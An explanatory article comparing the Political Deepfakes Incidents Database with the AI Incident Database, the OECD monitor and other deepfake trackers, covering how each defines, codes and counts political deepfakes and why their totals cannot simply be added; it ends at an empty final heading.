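# The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database and AI incident tracking

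## What is the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, and which trackers does it sit beside?

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database (PDID) is a collection of fake political images and videos, along with some real ones that people have called fake. Researchers at Purdue University find the items on social media and in the news, and record the same set of variables for each one. The database is meant for studying political misinformation, but it takes its name and part of its design from AI incident tracking, the practice of logging cases where AI systems contributed to harm. The natural comparisons are two general incident trackers: the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive, and the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (the OECD monitor), which draws on news coverage.

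### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and incidents

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip that someone has made or altered with AI so that it depicts something that did not happen. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tests detection software on PDID material, adds the condition that the result appears highly realistic. Much of what circulates in politics does not meet that condition. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, sorted 70 PDID items from the 2024 US presidential election and found that 78.3% were unrealistic. Several referred to P'Nut, a squirrel with an Instagram following whose killing by animal control had angered Donald Trump's supporters. Realistic fakes that showed their subject in a bad light, which is what most people picture when they hear the word "deepfake", made up 11.6%.

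A cheapfake is misleading media made by simpler means than advanced AI, such as cropping, splicing or editing in Photoshop. PDID also includes cheapfakes, which Lin and colleagues say can persuade people and do damage just as deepfakes can.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, but each tracker sets its own criteria for what counts. Political fakes are borderline cases because it may be impossible to show whom a given clip hurt.

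### Why people record AI incidents

The idea comes from industries with a longer history of accidents, such as aviation, where investigators log crashes and near misses in shared databases so that engineers elsewhere can correct a fault before it causes another crash. Sean McGregor made the comparison to AI in a 2021 paper on the AIID, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, arguing that the companies building AI systems kept making the same mistakes because they had no shared record of what had gone wrong.

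The comparison with aviation suits some AI failures better than others. A plane crash is a malfunction or an accident, but an image generator that produces a convincing fake of a senator is working as its user intended, and it may have no fault for engineers to correct. Deepfake records mostly show how people use the tools and whom they target.

### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AIID. The archive is organised into numbered incidents, and the editors attach one or more reports to each. They also link each incident to the people and organisations involved and record their roles, such as deployer of the system or party harmed.

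The AI Incident Database (AIID) also records political deepfakes. Its *electoral integrity* page lists Incident 669, a deepfake of Suharto, the late Indonesian president, that circulated before the country's February 2024 elections. The entry has one report and lists the Indonesian electorate as the harmed party. Incident 670, which has two reports, covers a whole practice, the growing use of deepfakes of dead politicians in Indian campaigns. It lists the same party twice as a deployer, as Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam and as DMK. In 2023, PDID's founders put the AIID's size at more than 500 incidents, which is only a minimum for its size today.

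The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its monitor largely with software that finds candidate events in news coverage and labels them. A typical entry is OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). It has a short summary tagged "AI generated", a passage explaining why the event was labelled an incident or a hazard, and a disclaimer that the contents are not the official views of the OECD or its members. The entry is based on news of a study by the Brazilian fact-checkers Agência Lupa and the institution FAAP, which found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images between February and June 2026. The monitor groups them all under this one entry. The software can pick up a Portuguese-language story that a small team of English-speaking coders would probably miss, but only after a journalist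 has written about the fakes.

Related projects include the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which catalogues ways AI systems fail, whether or not anyone has been harmed. *Spitting Images*, from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), is the closest to PDID in subject. It is an interactive map of major deepfake campaigns around elections worldwide, with coverage starting on 1 September 2023.

### The gap PDID's founders saw

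Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff founded PDID. Walker was then a doctoral student in political science at Purdue, where the other two are assistant professors and direct the Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL), which operates the database. The lab opened in 2022, according to Purdue University's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands*, and is part of the political science department. GRAIL contrasts its focus on social and domestic policy with the focus of better-known centres on computer science or international competition.

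Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, describe two groups of researchers who each lacked something the other had. The people collecting AI incidents, mainly technical researchers and AI generalists, had archives of real events but made little use of political science research on how messages spread, how group loyalty changes their effect, or how long the effect lasts after a rebuttal. Misinformation scholars knew those theories, but many of them studied deepfakes in the laboratory by showing volunteers clips that the researchers had made, and so learned little about the fakes that had reached the public. Existing deepfake collections, such as the Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset, were built largely to train and test detection software.

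Incident researchers already distinguished incidents from "issues", where harm is harder to detect, and Walker and colleagues place political misinformation among the issues. Voters see so much content over months, including replies and corrections, that analysts can seldom identify one fake as the cause of anything. Exceptions include a fabricated image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which was followed by a dip in the US stock market, and the mere accusation in Gabon that a video was a deepfake, which helped set off an attempted coup. The database's founders hoped that a catalogue of real cases would help supply the missing causal evidence. A catalogue cannot do that alone because it has no comparison group of people who never saw the fakes, but researchers can use its cases to build studies that include one.

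Later work supports the complaint about laboratory fakes, at least for detection. Lin and colleagues, including Walker and Daniel Schiff, compared the power spectra of PDID's fakes and laboratory ones, which measure how an image's detail divides between coarse and fine patterns. The two kinds differed clearly, probably because real-world fakes come from many different tools and platforms compress and shrink uploads. The team then tested existing detectors on PDID items and scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspect than a randomly chosen real item (50% is guesswork). The best detector from academia or government reached 74.78% on images and 73.67% on videos. The test set was small and mostly American, and many of the academic detectors had trained only on faces, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the general drop in performance.

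### How the collection works

Walker and colleagues began collecting cases in June 2023, when candidates in the US presidential primaries were starting to use deepfakes in their advertisements. They used snowball sampling, starting with news stories about prominent fakes and following links to further articles and posts, then following the links in those. This led them to cases as old as 2017. They left out audio at first, partly to keep the work manageable and partly because people tend to believe what they see, and they kept mainly to English-language material from the United States.

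Snowball sampling is a sensible way to start when nobody has a list of all the cases, but it biases the sample towards fakes that journalists found interesting. A clip that spread through private groups and never made the news had little chance of entering the early database, so the early counts reflect press attention more than how common political deepfakes were.

The team codes each case by hand in Airtable, an online spreadsheet with database features, following a codebook. The founders wrote the codebook by gathering a first sample of prominent fakes and revising the categories as they went, consulting the taxonomies of existing incident trackers. They wanted variables that were detailed enough to distinguish kinds of fakes and that a second coder could code the same way. They also kept some variables, such as the framing of a fake, for their importance in misinformation theory. The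 founders concede that some of the coding requires judgement. A coder can copy down the number of likes, but has to infer whether the maker meant a clip as satire or as an attack on someone's reputation.

By 2025 the routine was more systematic. Lin and colleagues describe analysts who check five large social media platforms every week. They use separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts, since a platform's algorithm may show different fakes to each side. The analysts still follow major news stories, and they add cases from other collections, including the AIID. Two people code every incident, and a third settles any disagreements they can't resolve. The weekly checks make the database less dependent on press coverage, although the analysts still see only what the platforms show those accounts.

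Students do most of the work on PDID. Schiff lists 31 contributors on a personal website, which also lists Walker as an assistant professor at the University of Georgia.

### Reception

The founders presented PDID to incident researchers first. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024), the proceedings version of their paper, appeared that March in the "AI Incidents and Best Practices" track of IAAI-24, a conference on applied AI in Vancouver. It also won the first paper award for work on AI incidents and best practices from Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI). CASMI's director, Kristian Hammond, praised such resources in the university's *Tracking Political Deepfakes* for giving policymakers "real examples of real harms". The founders had been more careful, including reported harm as one of many variables in their codebook and warning that it is hard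 to trace how a fake leads to its effects.

### Size and access

Lin and colleagues counted 939 images and 502 videos in PDID in October 2025. For a test that required firm answers about what was real, they dropped items whose authenticity was too hard to determine and had annotators and experts label the rest, which left 232 images and 173 videos. Outside fact-checkers had checked only a modest share of the database and had marked many of those items as unclear.

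The latest figure is about twice as large. It comes from Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), who read 3,053 PDID reports for *CivicBench*, a set of test clips for detection software. Of these reports, 1,059 were videos that had a summary and that coders had marked as deepfakes or as uncertain. A report may not correspond exactly to one image or video, so the two totals give only a rough idea of growth. The rise also doesn't measure how fast political deepfakes are spreading, because the team also changed how it searches and takes in cases from other people's collections.

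The founders put the database online through a public Airtable link and posted the codebook on the Open Science Framework, a repository for research materials. They intended PDID to be open to anyone, pending further thought about the risks of storing and redistributing fakes, and they exclude highly incendiary sexual or violent content. They also planned to keep a downloaded copy of each fake. Schiff's *Research Outputs* now lists PDID as a "living dataset" for research and journalism. Its users outside Purdue include the CivicBench team, at Indiana University, the University of Illinois Springfield and Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar.

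Lin and colleagues report that the team mainly collects English-language incidents, often from the United States, to keep the coding reliable. Fakes like the Brazilian ones in the OECD monitor would therefore mostly fall outside the database, though Schiff writes that the project tracks political deepfakes "globally".

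## How do the databases differ in what they count and how they describe it?

The three databases' totals depend heavily on what counts as one record. The OECD monitor has one entry for the 40 or more Brazilian fakes. PDID has a separate record for each image or video, so it would have at least 40 if its coders covered Brazil. The databases also differ on whether an entry must involve harm or an AI system, and on who writes the description.

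| | PDID | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | One image or video | One event or series of events, with one or more reports attached | A cluster of news articles |
| Is harm needed? | No; reported harm is one variable among many | Yes, alleged harm or near harm; editors file possible future harms as "issues" | Yes for an "incident"; possible harm makes a "hazard" |
| Is AI needed? | No; cheapfakes count, as do some real items that people have called fake | Yes | Yes |
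| Media types | Images and videos | Any, including audio | Any that the news covers, including cloned voices |
| Region | Mostly the United States, in English | Worldwide | Worldwide, from news in several languages |
| Coding | By hand, with two coders per item | Human editors, with some labels added by machine | Largely by machine |

### When many fakes become one record

Events are harder to count than videos because an event has no natural size. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2025 conference paper by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes the problems this causes for the AIID's editors. They reviewed the archive when it held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, looking for cases that were hard to handle under its editing rules.

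In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The archive has a single entry for the whole scandal, although the editors could have treated each family as a separate incident.

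Disinformation campaigns pose the same problem. The editors can give a fake its own incident number if journalists describe it in enough detail, as happened with a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. But when journalists merge many fakes into a story about a campaign, the editors may have only the campaign to record. How much a single AIID incident covers therefore depends partly on how journalists reported it.

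Incidents in the AI Incident Database vary widely in how much they cover. Incident 673, listed on the database's *Information manipulation actors* page, covers at least 129 deepfake videos and images from the run-up to South Korea's 2024 legislative election. Incident 674 covers manipulated election media in more than 50 countries. Each has one report attached, as does the Suharto deepfake, and each adds one to the total.

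The AIID partly addresses repeated incidents through what it calls variants, which its editors group under the original incident instead of giving them new numbers. A variant has the same causes and AI system as a known incident, and similar harms. This works better for a translation tool that keeps making the same offensive error than for political fakes, whose makers seldom disclose which software they used. Paeth and colleagues also see repeated incidents as a reason for specialised databases, and give PDID as their example.

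The OECD monitor's entries vary just as much in scope. OECD's *Senator Amy Klobuchar Targeted by Viral AI Deepfake Video* (2025) covers one clip, in which the senator appears to make vulgar remarks about an actress. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) covers a year of deepfakes of every kind and reports that their volume grew by nearly 900%. Any event within that trend could also have its own entry.

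Using software to group articles causes other problems. The OECD entry *Trump Administration Uses AI-Generated Deepfakes for Political Disinformation* draws on 22 articles in English, French and Arabic. Seven of the ten English articles have essentially the same headline, which suggests that they are copies of one agency story. Another is about disinformation before the COP30 climate summit and seems to have been included by mistake. The number of articles behind an entry is therefore a poor measure of how many fakes there were or how much they mattered.

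### Harm and AI as conditions of entry

The AIID's guidelines define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Near harm includes cases such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where only luck or circumstance prevented an accident. The editors keep a separate category, called "issues", for harm that has not yet happened or been detected. Paeth and colleagues plan to align this category with the OECD's "hazards", a term they expect to prevail.

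The OECD's May 2024 definition covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. Because it includes indirect harm, the definition can cover many political fakes.

Walker and colleagues include a fake in PDID if it features or comments on prominent political figures or groups, or on politically important issues or events, whether or not it hurt anyone.

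Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed a taxonomy for describing harm in AIID incidents, which the founders could use as a model. It separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually cannot be seen directly and often depends on social norms. Most of the harm people fear from political deepfakes is intangible, such as a false belief about a candidate or a general loss of trust. Paeth and colleagues warn that it is inherently hard to know whether an intangible harm occurred or merely could have.

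CSET's scheme also covered only part of the archive, with 214 incidents classified at the time of the editing study. Another 188 classifications came from the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which categorizes incidents by the technical cause of failure and so is of little use for deepfakes.

The AIID accepts some incidents without an identifiable victim. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more content about election fraud to users who already doubted the election's legitimacy. It is unclear whether any individual user was harmed, but the editors index such cases as harm to society. They admit that these cases are among the hardest to analyse and compare.

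### What PDID's coders record

PDID's codebook describes the fake itself in more detail. Walker and colleagues borrowed variables from the AIID and CSET schemes where they seemed relevant and practical to code. They do not give the origin of every variable, but they say that they took the policy sectors from CSET and combined them with US Census Bureau definitions. Both PDID and the AIID record the parties involved, but the AIID records who developed the AI system, who deployed it and whom it harmed, while PDID records who the source was, who shared the item and whom it targeted.

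The basic fields hold a link, a copy of the file, the format and a short summary. Other fields record views, likes, comments and shares, along with the sharer's occupation and number of followers. Coders note any response from the target, whether the sharer presented the item as real or fake, whether the item has a watermark or label, and whether an outside source has checked it. A separate field records visual signs of fakery, such as extra fingers or blurred faces.

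The main additions concern meaning and purpose. Coders choose one or more *communication goals*, such as political interference, reputational damage, satire, entertainment or education. Researchers can therefore distinguish an obvious joke from a forged confession when both are in the database.

Coders also separate the harm a fake *depicts* from the harm it reportedly *causes*. The fabricated image of an explosion at the Pentagon depicted violence and property damage that never happened. The reported harm was financial, through the dip in the stock market. A database with a single harm field would not distinguish between the two. Depicted harms also include discrimination, human rights violations and environmental damage. For reported harms, coders must give their evidence, such as a link to a news story.

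The most interpretive fields come from political communication research. Coders classify *framing* using five categories that Holli Semetko and Patti Valkenburg developed for press and television news: human interest, conflict, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. They code *narrative* by identifying the hero, villain, plot and moral, following a method that political scientists use to study stories about policy. Researchers can use these fields to study, for example, whether fakes about immigration cast migrants or officials as the villain.

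Coders are also most likely to disagree on these fields. Annotators' answers varied somewhat even on CSET's more concrete questions, which Paeth and colleagues attribute partly to differences in culture and personal experience. Choosing the villain of a meme surely leaves more room for disagreement. PDID's procedure for resolving disputes produces one final answer for each item, but a different team might have reached another.

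### One video in three schemes

In November 2025 the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the US Senate in Georgia, released an AI-generated video of Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff. The campaign made the video from Ossoff's Senate portrait, according to Murphy (2025) in *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one*. CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* reports that the fake Ossoff mocks farmers and defends the government shutdown.

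The AI Incident Database records this video as *Incident 1264*, dated 10 November 2025, with two reports attached, Murphy's opinion column and the CBS story. It lists Collins and the campaign as alleged deployers. It identifies the developers only as makers of deepfake and synthetic audio technology, presumably because nobody had identified the software. It lists five harmed parties: Ossoff, the general public, the public of Georgia, "epistemic integrity" and "democratic integrity". A machine classified the case under an MIT taxonomy as intentional misuse by a human, in the category that covers disinformation. The page shows no CSET classification.

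The nearest OECD entry, *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns*, from March 2026, is less specific. It describes a practice and names only the National Republican Senatorial Committee as using it. It mentions neither Collins nor Ossoff, so there is no sound basis for treating it as a record of the Georgia video. Its labels include reputational harm but list only the general public as an affected group. Someone studying attacks on particular candidates would have to go back to the news coverage.

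It is unconfirmed whether PDID has a record of the video, but the database's published fields show how a coder would describe it. The coder would record the item as a video, the Collins campaign as its source and sharer, and Ossoff as its target. The coder would also add view and share counts, which Incident 1264 lacks. The communication goals would probably be reputational damage and political interference, and the real-world context would be the election and the shutdown. The video plainly presents Ossoff as the villain. The frame could be conflict or responsibility, depending on whether the coder gave more weight to the insult to farmers or to the blame for the shutdown.

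Other fields would be harder to code. The campaign included a limited disclaimer, so a coder might hesitate over whether it presented the video as real. Murphy begins the column with a call from a friend who had seen the clip and was incredulous that Ossoff would say such things, which suggests that the disclaimer did not work on everyone. The target's response is also unclear, because the accusation Murphy quotes, that Collins was trying to deceive voters, came from a Georgia Democratic Party spokesperson rather than Ossoff. Collins's campaign promised to stay "at the forefront" of such tactics, which would be useful to record, but the published list has no obvious field for it.

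The databases would differ most in how they treat harm. The AIID lists five harmed parties for Incident 1264, while a PDID coder might leave the field for reported harm empty, because criticism from the other party is not evidence of actual political interference and one puzzled viewer is weak evidence at best. The AIID records what people allege, which suits an archive meant to warn of problems early. PDID's stricter field is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how often a harm has been documented.

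### Material that one database takes and another leaves out

PDID's broad rule includes material that the incident trackers would exclude. A cheapfake made in Photoshop cannot be an AI incident because it involves no AI system. Satire can enter the AIID if somebody alleges harm, but PDID includes it with or without such an allegation.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is broader in other ways. Its Incident 648 is an audio clip that appeared on the eve of Pakistan's 2024 general election. The clip, attributed to former prime minister Imran Khan, urged his party to boycott the vote. PDID would have excluded it at launch because it was audio and probably also because it concerned Pakistan.

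PDID's figures will also understate how often sexual deepfakes target politicians, because its exclusion of highly incendiary content could keep out a sexual deepfake of a senator. The exclusion is reasonable, since Walker and colleagues wanted to spare people the psychological harm of seeing such material. The AI Incident Database (AIID) can cover sexual deepfakes with less risk because its entries consist of summaries and reports, whereas PDID was designed to keep the fake itself. For example, the AIID's *Unknown deepfake technology* page lists a case with 19 reports about Bree Smith, a Nashville meteorologist whose likeness reportedly featured in a sextortion campaign involving apparently AI-generated content.

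The databases also differ in how they receive cases. The AIID invites submissions from the public, and Paeth and colleagues thank 96 named contributors. PDID's founders listed public reporting as a later goal, along with audio, more languages and more countries, for which they hoped to find local partners. There is little sign that PDID's basic limits have changed. Schonauer (2026), summarising an April 2026 Guardian story in *In Focus*, wrote that GRAIL had catalogued more than 1,000 social media posts, all in English, with fake images or videos since the start of 2025. The summary does not mention audio.

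### Four kinds of political deepfake

PDID's broad rule matters most for fakes that nobody is likely to believe. Wack and colleagues sorted their sample from the 2024 US presidential election into four named categories, based on whether each item was realistic and whether it showed its subject in a good or bad light.

| | Negative portrayal | Positive portrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Darkfake: 11.6% | Glowfake: 10.1% |
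| Unrealistic | Foefake: 34.8% | Fanfake: 43.5% |

The article gives the sample as 70 items, but the percentages fit 69: 8 darkfakes, 7 glowfakes, 24 foefakes and 30 fanfakes. One item probably dropped out of the analysis. With so few items, the shares would shift noticeably if the coders had classified a few of them differently. The article also reports that newer tools were no more likely than traditional editing to produce darkfakes, but about eight darkfakes are too few to rule out a real difference.

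In the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo's team released a darkfake attacking Zohran Mamdani and a glowfake of Cuomo doing various jobs around the city. California Governor Gavin Newsom made a foefake about Donald Trump's renovation of the White House ballroom. The White House has shared fanfakes of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman. The Ossoff video would count as a darkfake if coders found it realistic.

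Many of these items would probably not meet a harm-based test. A fanfake of Trump as Superman deceives almost nobody and damages no one's reputation, so an AIID editor would have no obvious harm to record. Foefakes come closer to qualifying because they attack someone, although newspaper cartoons do that too. Wack and colleagues argue that unrealistic fakes can still influence people through humour, emotion and repeated association. If so, the effect may build up over hundreds of images even if no single image amounts to an incident.

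An entry for a whole practice avoids this difficulty. The OECD entry on Trump's deepfakes covers images that glorify the president, racist depictions and attacks on opponents. According to its machine-written explanation, together they count as an incident because they misled the public and harmed communities. Some of the underlying articles did report that users had been deceived. But the Superman image qualifies largely because it is grouped with the others, and it would probably not qualify on its own.

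## What have the databases shared, and can their counts be combined?

PDID's founders received a coding scheme and advice from the teams behind other trackers, and PDID's analysts now take some of their cases from the AIID. The founders hoped to link the databases so users could match records between them, but in 2023 they were still discussing how. Researchers at Northwestern University have since pooled PDID with other collections by hand. Simply adding the databases' totals would not give a valid combined count, because the trackers count different things and often copy cases from one another.

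### What changed hands

CSET gave Walker and colleagues access to its harms taxonomy and its accompanying codebook. The AIID and AVID teams gave feedback on interoperability, the ability of databases to exchange or match records because their fields and identifiers correspond.

The founders then adapted the scheme to cover political and social harms, which made the databases harder to compare. A harm code in PDID may have no exact equivalent in CSET's scheme, so anyone comparing the two would first have to decide which categories match.

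Cases from the AIID also go into PDID, but Walker and colleagues mention no transfer in the other direction.

### What the founders planned

The 2023 paper refers to "ongoing conversations" with the AIID and AVID about making PDID work with other reporting tools. The founders also hoped to engage with government reporting schemes later. Public reporting would first need a system for receiving and checking reports. The founders intended to follow the FAIR principles, which call for research data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. They presented all of these as goals that depended on money, staff and infrastructure.

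To create a working link between the databases, the teams could add the number of the matching AIID incident to each PDID record, for example, or use software to pass new cases from one database to the other. Walker and colleagues describe no such link. Their overview of PDID's variables has no field for another database's number, although the full codebook is longer and may include one. It is unconfirmed whether the teams have built a link since.

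### How the Northwestern team pooled its sources

For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) built the USPED2024 dataset to test whether deepfakes clustered around major events in the 2024 US presidential campaign. They gathered items from PDID, a group of fact-checkers and Google Alerts for the word "deepfake".

They list the AIID among the fact-checkers, alongside AFP Fact Check, FactCheck.org, OpenSecrets, PolitiFact and Snopes. That is odd, because the AIID's editors archive reports of alleged harm and do not themselves test whether a clip is genuine. PDID also includes cases from the AIID, so the two databases overlap.

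The search produced 414 items. The researchers screened each one by hand to see whether it showed or referred to a political figure, and made these exclusions:

| Reason for exclusion | Items |
|---|---|
| Published outside May to December 2024 | 106 |
| No longer available online | 59 |
| Found on a website rather than social media | 16 |
| Posted on a platform with too few deepfakes in the sample | 2 |
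| **Left in the dataset** | **231** |

When the same fake appeared on several platforms, the team made one record listing all the known sources. They took the likes, shares and views from the platform where the fake was still accessible. This avoids counting a fake twice but leaves out the audience for the other copies. The article does not explain how the team decided that two posts contained the same fake, and it mentions no shared identifier that could have helped.

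The final figure of 231 is the sum of 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. According to a footnote, a video with sound counts as both a video and an audio clip, so if any clip is in both groups, the dataset contains fewer than 231 distinct fakes.

The researchers recorded the source of each item, but the article does not report what share came from each source, so it is unclear how much of USPED2024 came from PDID. Someone with the data could work this out, but access is limited to academics who accept an ethical usage policy.

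The missing breakdown matters for the study's main result. The team reports that deepfakes tended to appear three or four days before major campaign events, although the correlation was weak, peaking at 0.21. Nearly two thirds of the fakes (149 of 231) appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August, just before the Democratic National Convention, though the dataset was meant to cover eight months. This cluster may reflect a real surge, but a few news stories that each linked to dozens of images could also have produced it, especially if PDID's coders followed the links. A count by source would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that their sources may have introduced biases towards some platforms or topics.

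Another 45 posts disappeared during the study, in addition to the 59 items that were already offline. Moderators or users had removed them or made them private before anyone collected the figures, so the team left them out of its engagement analysis. PDID's plan to save a copy of each fake would preserve the content in such cases, but not the later view counts.

Postiglione and colleagues note that PDID has no licence, so other researchers have no stated terms for copying or republishing its contents. This falls short of the founders' FAIR goal, since reusable data normally comes with a licence. The Northwestern team released its own dataset under a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial use.

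### Other deepfake trackers

GMF's map, *Spitting Images*, mostly covers national elections. Its team counts a whole campaign as one instance if several fakes tell the same story at about the same time. An instance must have international news coverage or a fact-check, and GMF looks for a second source when only a small or local outlet has reported it. The team uses Google news alerts and public submissions, and names the AIID as one of its sources. It deletes items that turn out to be authentic, whereas PDID may keep them.

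GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. Audio featured in 69% of instances and 44% combined different media, so at least a quarter must have been audio alone, the format that PDID left out at launch.

The *Deepfakes Tracker*, from the Social Media Lab at Toronto Metropolitan University, is a searchable dashboard of work by professional fact-checkers. Each entry is a fact-check, so a clip that three organisations debunked could appear three times. The tracker also covers real footage presented out of context.

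The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that monitors US political advertising, counts ads. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the project had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026) dates that total to 11 October 2026.

Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how the team identifies ads that use AI. The team includes an ad if it carries an AI disclaimer, if the press or the ad-tracking firm AdImpact has reported that it uses AI, or if the project's coders suspect AI and colleagues confirm it. AdImpact also supplies the spending estimates. Many of these ads may not be deepfakes, because an ad can use AI for its scenery without showing anyone doing something they did not do.

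The project had found 33 such ads by May and at least 164 by early September. Part of that rise is probably because candidates run more ads of every kind as an election approaches. The project also calls its totals an undercount. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz explains that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses of AI, partly because federal law does not require a label.

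The cybersecurity company Surfshark counts events reported in the news media. Gibson (2026), in *Surge in election-related deepfakes*, reports Surfshark's total as 235 election-related incidents in 46 countries, including 87 in the United States. The article also refers to deepfake "campaigns", so the unit of counting is not entirely clear. Surfshark's earlier election study, *Global map* (2025), also drew on media reports but included only the latest affected election in each country, so it cannot serve as a baseline for the 235 incidents.

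Several of the larger counts come from companies that sell protection against deepfakes or other online threats. Their figures aren't necessarily wrong, but these companies benefit from alarming totals and have little commercial reason to use a narrow definition. The Wesleyan project, by contrast, relies on its university and the Knight Foundation for its 2026 tracking.

### The same cases in several totals

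In its general research on deepfakes, Surfshark (2025) merged AIID records with those of Resemble AI, a company that makes deepfake detection software. Surfshark's *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026) added the OECD monitor as a source and counted 2,430 incidents between 2020 and September 2026, including scams and other non-political cases. It is unclear from Gibson's article whether the count of 235 election incidents also draws on the AIID.

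According to its methodology section, Surfshark counts an incident affecting several countries once in the global total. The section does not explain how the researchers recognised an event that appeared in more than one source. They must have removed or combined some entries, because the merged data contain 970 incidents for 2025, while Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* alone has 1,567. According to the data-graphics site Voronoi, Resemble AI had already reduced 3,253 news stories to those 1,567 incidents.

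A Cybernews study also used Resemble AI's database, where it found 156 incidents targeting serving US officials over two years, according to TechRadar's *New report claims Trump is the most-deepfaked US politicians*. Adding that figure to Surfshark's or Resemble AI's would probably count many of the same events more than once.

Totals from separate collections can differ widely. The detection startup identifAI found 3,165 deepfake incidents in March 2026 alone, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. Surfshark found 809 in the first nine months of that year. *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents* (Williams, 2026) reports that political manipulation made up 24.6% of identifAI's cases. That would be roughly 2,500 political incidents since 2020, about ten times Surfshark's figure for elections. Political manipulation is a broader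 category than elections, but the size of the gap suggests that the two companies also use the word "incident" differently.

The trackers' counts differ even when they cover the same election. Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found 16 viral cases during the UK's 2024 general election. GMF found four.

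| Election | Who counted | Total | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Surfshark, reported by Gibson | 28 | Incidents in the news during 2024 |
| US, 2024 | GMF | 36 | Campaigns and single fakes that drew wide attention |
| US, 2024 | Postiglione and colleagues | 231 | Images, videos and audio clips from May to December |
| UK, 2024 | GMF | 4 | Campaigns and single fakes that drew wide attention |
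| UK, 2024 | Alan Turing Institute, reported by Biometric Update | 16 | Viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes |

Even the definition of "deepfake" varies between counts. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, identified 82 deepfakes of public figures from 38 countries in the year to July 2024. Its definition covers only audio and video, so it would exclude the 169 images in USPED2024.

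### Why posts, ads, events and fact-checks do not add up

Raw Story describes a series of AI-generated ads in which Senator Jon Ossoff receives beauty treatments. The Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with Senate Republicans, ran them in Georgia in 2026. The Wesleyan team would count each ad, and PDID's coders would make a record for each video. Under GMF's rules, the series would probably be one instance, because the ads share a story and a period. The number of records in the Toronto dashboard would depend on how many fact-checkers wrote about the ads. If there were five ads and two fact-checks, the four totals would add up to 13, which is not a count of ads, instances or fact-checks.

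Combining counts is also difficult because the databases group events differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists a fake phone call from early 2024, in which President Biden's cloned voice misled New Hampshire voters, as one incident with 14 reports. OECD's *Global AI Deepfakes Fuel Election and Disinformation Crisis* (2025) covers fake audio of Biden in the same entry as a Slovak election recording and an imitation of Emmanuel Macron. Removing that entry as a duplicate of the AIID's incident would lose the other fakes, but keeping both entries might count the Biden call twice.

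### What a common identifier would fix

A common identifier would have to work at two levels. Each distinct image or clip would need a number that stayed the same when people reposted it on another platform. Each event would need a number too, and the databases would have to record which images and clips belonged to which events. PDID could then keep its separate records for individual fakes and link those from the same event to a single AIID incident. Researchers could count either fakes or events, and could remove duplicates without comparing hundreds of posts by eye.

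Matched records would also help researchers estimate how many fakes the trackers had missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals and checking how many turn up in a second catch. If one tracker has *a* fakes, another has *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. Suppose the trackers had 200 and 100 fakes, with 50 in common. Together they would have 250 distinct fakes, and the estimated total would be 400, so about 150 would be missing from both.

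The calculation assumes that a fake in one tracker is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. Deepfake trackers violate that assumption because they draw on the same news and on one another. This inflates their overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate could still serve as a rough minimum if both trackers covered the same country, period and types of media.

Combining the trackers' counts would not show how common deepfakes are among everything voters see, because the trackers do not collect ordinary posts for comparison. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) did measure a rate in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*. They found that 5.86% of election-related images on X, Bluesky and Reddit were deepfakes, a term they use for AI-generated images in general. Most were benign, and the harmful ones drew very little attention.

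## Does a deepfake database strengthen the case for AI incident reporting?

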